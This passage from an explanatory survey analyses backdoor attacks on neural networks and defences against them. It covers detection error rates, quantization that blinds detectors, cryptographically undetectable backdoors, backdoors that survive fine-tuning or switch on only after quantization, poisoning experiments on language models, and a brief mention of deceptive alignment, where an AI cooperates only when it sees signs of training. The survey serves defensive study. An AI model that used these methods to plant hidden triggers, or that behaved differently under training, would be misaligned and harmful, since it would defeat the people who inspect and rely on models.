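| Input-Aware | GTSRB | 38.33 / 38.33 | 92.17 / 86.65 |
| Input-Aware | CelebA | 98.42 / 93.31 | 42.15 / 13.60 |

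Here, unlike in most cases, it's reasonable to compare an ASR with an FAR, because these triggers worked on more than 99.6% of images before any countermeasure. By the inequality, the FAR differs from the ASR after refusal by at most about 0.3 points. The FRR can also be compared with lost accuracy. An FRR of 5% lowers accuracy by at most 5 points, even if every refusal counts as an error, so if anything the comparison puts input checking at a slight disadvantage.

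Neither method is better overall. At the 5% setting, pruning removed the patch backdoor completely on CIFAR-10, while input checking missed 78.9% of the triggered images. On traffic signs, input checking did better, with an FAR of 0.4%, while pruning left an ASR of 48%. The results also depend on the chosen FRR. Raising it from 5% to 10% on CIFAR-10 cut the FAR for patches from 78.9% to 0.65%, so someone who tested only at 5% would conclude that the detector had failed.

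Both methods also depend on Neural Cleanse flagging the model. It did not flag the CIFAR-10 network with the Input-Aware backdoor, or the WaNet networks on any data set except GTSRB. Without a flagged label, the methods had no trigger to prune or check against, and the ASR in those networks stayed above 99%. Leaving these cases out of a table or average makes both methods look better than they would be in practice.

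### Filtering the training data and retraining

For a detector of poisoned training samples, no such inequality links the error rates to the ASR, because removing training images and retraining produces a different model with its own ASR and accuracy. Flagging a live input doesn't change the model.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a filter has an FRR and an FAR of 5% each. It removes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, leaving 25 poisoned images among 47,050. The poisoning rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.05%. The ASR could still be close to 100% if 25 images are enough to teach the network the trigger, and otherwise could be close to zero. It won't necessarily be 5%, or 5% of what it was, so the only way to find it is to retrain the network and measure it.

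Guo and colleagues measured how ASR depends on the number of poisoned images when none are filtered out. They used three attacks on CIFAR-10: a visible patch, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern, and AdapBlend. To make the backdoor harder to detect, AdapBlend includes "cover samples", images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label.

| Poisoned images | Patch | High-frequency pattern | AdapBlend |
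|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 99% | 70% | 51% |

A filter with an FAR of 6% would miss 150 of 2,500 poisoned images. Going by these figures, the patch attack could still have an ASR of 99%, and AdapBlend 51%. These ASRs are only a rough guide, because a filter doesn't miss images at random. It may miss the ones with the faintest triggers, which could have less effect on the network.

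Guo and colleagues' own method, PGRL, filters the data during training. It ignores images whose labels don't match what the model has learned so far, and unlearns images that lie far from a few trusted examples of their class. It missed 14% of the poison (about 21 images) when the training set contained 150 AdapBlend images, and 4% (about 100) when it contained 2,500, yet the finished model's ASR was below 2% in both cases. Another method, ESTI, found 99% of the poison when there were 150 AdapBlend images, but Guo and colleagues list it among the methods that fail completely against this attack at both poisoning rates. The 99% figure may be an error, since ESTI's detection results were much worse in the other AdapBlend tests. If it's correct, ESTI failed to stop the attack even though it missed a smaller share of the poison than PGRL did.

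How a false rejection affects accuracy depends on how the method treats the images it flags. PGRL needs a few trusted images. When Guo and colleagues cut their number from 100 to 10, the FRR rose from 2% to 7% and accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, while the FAR and the ASR both stayed at 1%. They attribute the loss to PGRL unlearning clean images it has wrongly flagged, which interferes with the real task. DBD avoids this problem because it doesn't unlearn the images it flags.

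### Detection at 0%, attack success above 99%

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, report that storing a model's weights as 8-bit integers reduced the detection rate of five countermeasures to 0%, while ASR stayed above 99%. Companies widely use this kind of compression, called quantization, to make models smaller and faster. If it really disabled detectors without disabling backdoors, scanning a model in its deployed form would be pointless.

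In a small experiment, Pandey and Ye backdoored two ResNet-18 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB, by adding a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to 10% of the training images. They ran five detection methods on each network. The methods detected the backdoor in two of ten tests with full-precision 32-bit weights and in none of the ten with 8-bit weights. The attack success rate was 99.8% for one network and 99.4% for the other at both precisions.

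Both detections came from Neural Cleanse. The other four methods found nothing even at full precision, so quantization can't have made them worse. Some of them had little chance of finding a backdoor. In this study, STRIP flags a model if more than 5% of held-out clean images have an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images, but about 5% should fall below that line whether or not the model has a backdoor. Fine-Pruning is a defence, but Pandey and Ye turned it into a detector that flags a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons are dormant. They don't report how pruning would have changed the ASR. They tested no clean models, so the study gives no FRR.

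Neural Cleanse detected two of two models at full precision and none of two at 8 bits. By the sample-size formula for tests of whole models, missing both is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 78%. The trigger sizes are better evidence that detection really failed at 8 bits. For the CIFAR-10 network at full precision, the reconstructed trigger for the target label had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every label's trigger had the same size, 27.9.

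Pandey and Ye think that an 8-bit network has a loss surface too flat and broken for the search to follow. Identical sizes could also mean that the search got no usable gradient from the 8-bit software, so only its penalty on size had any effect. Their 4-bit tests fit the second explanation better. In those tests, they rounded the weights more coarsely but ran the network in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Neural Cleanse still flagged the traffic-sign network, but it missed the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy had dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%.

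The ASR in this study, a, is that of the model itself, and a detector that judges whole models doesn't change it. If the detector passes a backdoored model and the operator has no other protection, the attack succeeds at the full rate of 99%. If the detector flags the model and the operator refuses to use it, the attack fails. So over many backdoored models with a similar a, the average ASR is a times the detector's FAR. Multiplying the two rates is valid here because the verdict applies to the whole model.

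Other work supports the claim that ordinary backdoors can survive 8-bit storage. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoored ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet kept an ASR of about 99% at 8 bits. But in some of the vision-language models in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), 8-bit quantization stopped the backdoor or ruined the model.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors on the full-precision model, before quantization. This is sensible for the attack they tested, but an attacker can also build a backdoor that quantization switches on. One such network in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* had an ASR of 1.29% at full precision and about 99% at 8 bits. Checking only the full-precision version would have meant testing the network when its trigger hardly worked, so an operator who quantizes a model from an untrusted source has reason to check it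 both before and after quantization.

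## Whether a backdoor can be removed without being detected

Defences such as fine-tuning skip detection, but they do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Theorists have shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test of the model will find, and that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors anyway. So far, the proofs of removal cover only tasks much simpler than recognising photographs.

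### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Can the bank tell this model from one trained honestly?

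They prove that it can't, on three assumptions:

1. The bank's test has to finish in a reasonable time. Formally, the number of steps may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.
2. Certain mathematical problems that cryptographers already rely on are too hard to solve in that time.
3. The attacker controls the finished model, or at least the random numbers that go into training it.

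Here, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones. The test's false rejection rate (FRR) and false acceptance rate (FAR) then add up to almost 1. For example, a test that flags 5% of honest models misses about 95% of backdoored ones, which is no better than flagging 5% of models at random.

The first of their two main constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. This works with any model and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A bank that can only send queries can't tell the altered model from the original. Even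 if it reads the weights, it can't find an input on which the two models differ, though it may well notice the signature checker.

The second construction withstands a full inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer has random weights and whose training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on clean data, but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding a small vector, the key, to any input reverses the sign of every feature in the first layer, which reverses the classification. Telling the doctored weights from ordinary ones is as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem whose difficulty is also the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

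If these assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient detector that reliably catches every backdoored model. Detectors can still catch ordinary backdoors, such as the one triggered by the square in the corner of a digit. The bank could also block the second attack by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. The theorems apply only to judging the model alone, so the bank might still be able to recognise a triggered application when one arrives, or repair the model without knowing whether it needs repair.

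Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion through statistics in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat detection as a hypothesis test and prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Every useful detector must therefore make some assumption about the attacker, even if its designers don't state it. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes a small trigger that works on every image. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

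### Washing a model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can remove a backdoor without first finding it. The paper uses a comparison it credits to Or Zamir: people can wash germs off their hands without seeing them, and washing clean hands does no harm.

Their approach builds on a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs, known as random self-reducibility. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user takes three steps:

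1. Pick a random number u.
2. Ask P for x + u and for y − u.
3. Ask P to add the two results.

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y whenever all three calls are right. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 20, correct calls give 57, 65 and then 22, which is the remainder when 122 is divided by 100. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. That is worse than a single call to P, but each new trial uses a different u and so different inputs. A majority vote over 101 trials therefore gives the right answer about 99% of the time.

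The vote helps most on the inputs that P gets wrong. Asking P directly about one of these inputs always gives the wrong answer, while the vote is usually right on these inputs too, and the user doesn't have to look for the errors.

The trick works only if the errors are random. An attacker could corrupt every addition whose answer is 22. With n = 100, that is only 1% of additions, but the last call in each trial would nearly always be one of them, so the vote would give the wrong answer for x = 37 and y = 85. To be secure against an attacker, a method must query the model only on inputs that look ordinary, whatever input the user cares about. The constructions in the 2024 paper have this property.

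It also separates them from an earlier idea in the 2022 paper, which is to average the model's answers over noisy copies of an input. Averaging needs no detection either, and it neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too.

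### What counts as clean

A defender who can't detect the backdoor can't check that it has gone, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues need a definition of success that doesn't mention the backdoor. They define it as sameness to a clean model. For each task, the defender fixes a "canonical" distribution of models, such as those that honest training would produce. The method is secure if its output is practically indistinguishable from a random draw from that distribution, whichever suspect model the attacker supplied. The argument for trusting the output then has two premises:

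- The user would trust a model drawn from the canonical distribution.
- The measure of sameness covers everything she cares about.

In the strictest version, no event is noticeably more likely under one of the two distributions than under the other. For any trigger the attacker prepared, the attack success rate (ASR) on the cleaned model must then be, on average, almost the same as on a canonical model. It needn't be zero, since canonical models also make mistakes.

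The suspect model only has to be accurate enough on ordinary inputs. A defender can check this with a modest number of labelled examples, without knowing the trigger, the target label or the ASR. The definition also covers backdoors without a trigger, such as a tax-screening model that secretly clears everyone on a list of the supplier's friends.

A user with enough clean data could always replace a suspect model by training a new one, so a mitigation method is worth having only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model, while local mitigation produces only the answer a clean model would give for one input and can therefore take far fewer resources.

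### The tasks with a proof

The global method works on functions of yes-or-no inputs. One can write any such function as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method requires the true labels to follow a function that is "heavy", meaning that every parity it uses has a weight of at least some value τ. It has three steps:

1. Query the suspect model to find the parities with large weights.
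2. Discard the model's own weights and estimate new ones from trusted labelled examples.
3. Add up the parities with their new weights to get the clean model.

A suspect model that agrees with the true function on nearly all inputs must give each parity nearly the same weight, so the attacker can't hide a heavily weighted parity or add a false one. The defender takes only the list of parities from the suspect model, and that list is the same whatever the attacker did. For some functions, finding the list is the part of learning that takes the most computation, which is why the suspect model is worth using.

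Heavy functions include shallow decision trees, which classify an input using a few yes-or-no questions. But the proof requires the suspect model to be very accurate, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)² when labels take only two values. For a tree that uses at most four questions about 16 yes-or-no features, τ is 1/8, so the model can be wrong on at most seven of the 65,536 possible inputs. The proof also assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

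The main local methods are for numerical predictions that are close to a linear function of n features. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each alone looks like an ordinary random input. She queries the suspect model at both points and estimates the value at x* by extending the line through the two answers. She repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. This requires no trusted data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

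Extending the line also magnifies errors. In the basic version, the suspect model must be about 20n times more precise than the answer the defender wants, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, she can guarantee a house price to within $2,000 only if the suspect model is within $1 on almost every house. The attacker can still shift the answer by any amount within that margin. A refined version stops him from biasing the average answer and magnifies errors less, but it requires some trusted examples and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless. A version for polynomials magnifies errors far more as the degree rises.

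Some restriction on the true labels is unavoidable. If the labels have no pattern, asking a model about one input reveals nothing about any other, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defender limited to queries then has no advantage over learning the task from scratch. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the answers of a language model have enough structure of the right kind. The paper describes its evidence for practical use as preliminary.

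### Flagging the trigger as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use "defence" in the broad sense and mean by it the detection of a trigger at run time. They chose this setting because of the 2022 result on detecting backdoors in models. Seeing the input gives the defender information that an inspector of the model alone doesn't have. They describe the problem as a game:

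1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It is valid if it disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with x*. She sees the function's full description and must accept or reject the input.

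The defender wins if she accepts the random input or rejects the trigger, or if the attacker's f* isn't valid. A class of functions is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method lets her win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

When the backdoor is valid, the chance of winning follows directly from the two error rates:

P(win) = ½(1 − FRR) + ½(1 − FAR) = 1 − (FRR + FAR)/2

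A confidence of 99% therefore means that the two rates add up to at most 2%. Accepting everything wins half the time.

With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate some sets of three points in every way but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class with VC dimension d, the best confidence is

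max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If d is a million, the backdoor has to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the defender learns from random inputs. She labels a sample of them with the function she received and uses the sample to predict the label of the input in question. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so its labels match those of the original function f. She repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the label the received function gives it. A valid backdoor must change the label of the trigger x*, so predicting the original label is enough to expose it.

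The reverse is also true when there are only two labels, because a defender who knows that an input is the trigger can flip the backdoored answer to recover the original. Detection and repair are then the same problem in this game. With ten labels, she would know that the answer was wrong but not which of the other nine was right.

### When the defender has limited time

The voting method can take exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any reasonably fast computation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, given two programs of the same size that do the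 same thing, nobody can tell which one was scrambled.

In this attack, f is a scrambled program whose labels look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored f* is a scrambled program that gives the same labels as f except on x*, where it gives the opposite label. The attacker also removes from f* the part of the key needed to work out the original label of x*. The defender can't tell whether the label she sees is the original or the flipped one, so no efficient method wins noticeably more than half the time. Yet the backdoor changes the label of only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, and with unlimited time she would almost always win.

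For decision trees, by contrast, a defender can do better than learning. Suppose a tree has 1,000 end points and all inputs are equally likely. The defender rejects any input that goes through 20 or more questions to get its label. At most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, of random inputs go that deep, so the FRR is at most about 0.1%. If a backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, its trigger must go through more than 20 questions in either the original or the backdoored tree. A randomly chosen trigger rarely goes that deep in the original, so it usually does in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects it. The FAR is therefore also at most about 0.1%. This check takes no longer than using the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they examine how the model reached its answer, and the researchers hope similar defences can be found for richer models.

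### Who picks the input

The two papers from 2024 give the attacker different powers.

| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (local mitigation) | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs and the true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to be judged | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender sees of the model | Only its answers | Its full description |
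| Correctly labelled data | Needed by some methods | None |
| What she has to produce | The answer of a clean model, nearly enough | A verdict equivalent to the original model's exact answer |

Both restrictions on the attacker matter. If he could choose the true labels in the first setting, he could pick a task without any pattern, and cleaning the model would take at least as much work as training a new one. If he knew the trigger x* before choosing f in the second setting, he could make the two cases look identical. For example, he could choose an f that gives label 1 only to x*, and an f* that gives label 1 only to another input picked at random. In both cases, the defender would see a function that gives label 1 to one random input, together with a different random input labelled 0.

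A real attacker usually chooses the trigger but not the task, which is closer to the first setting. The guarantee in the second setting doesn't cover an attacker who can choose a trigger that is especially easy to hide. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for deceptive alignment, the application that interests them most, because the "trigger" there isn't drawn at random either. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training.

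### Attackers who can only poison the data

The undetectable backdoors of 2022 require the attacker to tamper with the model or its random numbers, but many attackers can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that a defender can learn the same rule if she knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A procedure that plants the rule has, in effect, learned it from the examples, so the defender can run the procedure herself. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

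Kaneko tested two secret-key rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This limits the attacker more than it helps a typical defender, who has no labelled triggers. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstruction from detection and removal. A defender might notice that a model has a backdoor, or remove it by fine-tuning, without learning the rule.

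### Undetectable backdoors in modern networks

Researchers have since tried to extend undetectability to the networks people use in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Kalavasis and colleagues that converts a network into a circuit, adds a backdoor, hides it with indistinguishability obfuscation and converts the circuit back into a network. The backdoor is then undetectable even to someone who reads the weights, but the work is theoretical and includes no tests on real networks.

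Eggen and colleagues built an attack for ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), two common image classifiers. They added a layer before the output and trained the network normally. They then stretched that layer's weights along a direction that separates a source class from a target class, and merged the layer into the output layer so that the architecture looked unchanged. Finally, they computed a pattern that pushes images of the source class along the stretched direction.

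They conjecture that nobody can detect the change in practice, but they have no proof. The 2022 proof relied on a random secret direction, and the direction used here isn't random. The conjecture assumes that the customer has no clean model to compare with and can't train one.

The removal methods tested were pruning, clipping extreme weights and adding noise to the weights, each limited to a 5% loss of accuracy. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for five of the 16 combinations of network and classes. The "clean" column gives the ASR of the same triggers on a network without the backdoor.

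| Network | Source → target | Clean | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast → basophil (blood cells) | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18 | Lymphocytes → debris (tissue) | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| ViT | Lymphocyte → monocyte (blood cells) | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
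| ViT | Car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The first row is strong evidence that the attack works, because the backdoor makes the trigger much more effective and survives all three defences. In the last row, the trigger works almost as well on the clean network, so it is mostly an ordinary adversarial example, and removing the backdoor can't be expected to stop it.

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. The second and third rows don't quite fit this claim. Clipping reduced the ASR for erythroblasts to 54%, which is within the margin of error of the 49% on a clean network. Compared with a clean model, clipping removed nearly all of the attacker's effect, although the trigger would still work about half the time.

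They also fine-tuned backdoored networks for five epochs, with and without pruning first, and report that the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high. They accept that enough fine-tuning would always remove the backdoor, since it eventually amounts to retraining. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on every class and this attack is aimed at one. In one ResNet18 network, the attack also lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 93% to 84%, a drop that a customer might notice.

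### Detection without repair

A defender can also find a backdoor but be unable to train it away. The signature checker from the 2022 paper is visible to someone who reads the weights carefully, because its designers did not try to hide it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and only a proportional increase in size, so that it gives the same answers but has zero gradient for every loss function. Fine-tuning changes weights by following the gradient, so it would leave this network unchanged.

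Unlearning wouldn't help either, because it needs triggered inputs, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature. For the same reason, the defender can't measure the ASR, even though she knows the backdoor is there. She could still cut the checker out by hand if she can separate it from the rest of the network. She could also leave the backdoor in place, run the checker herself on every input, and refuse any input it accepts. That would catch every triggered input and almost never refuse a clean one.

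A network that never changes under fine-tuning would make most buyers suspicious, so protecting a backdoor from removal in this way makes it easier to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not settle whether an attacker can build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning and also stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.
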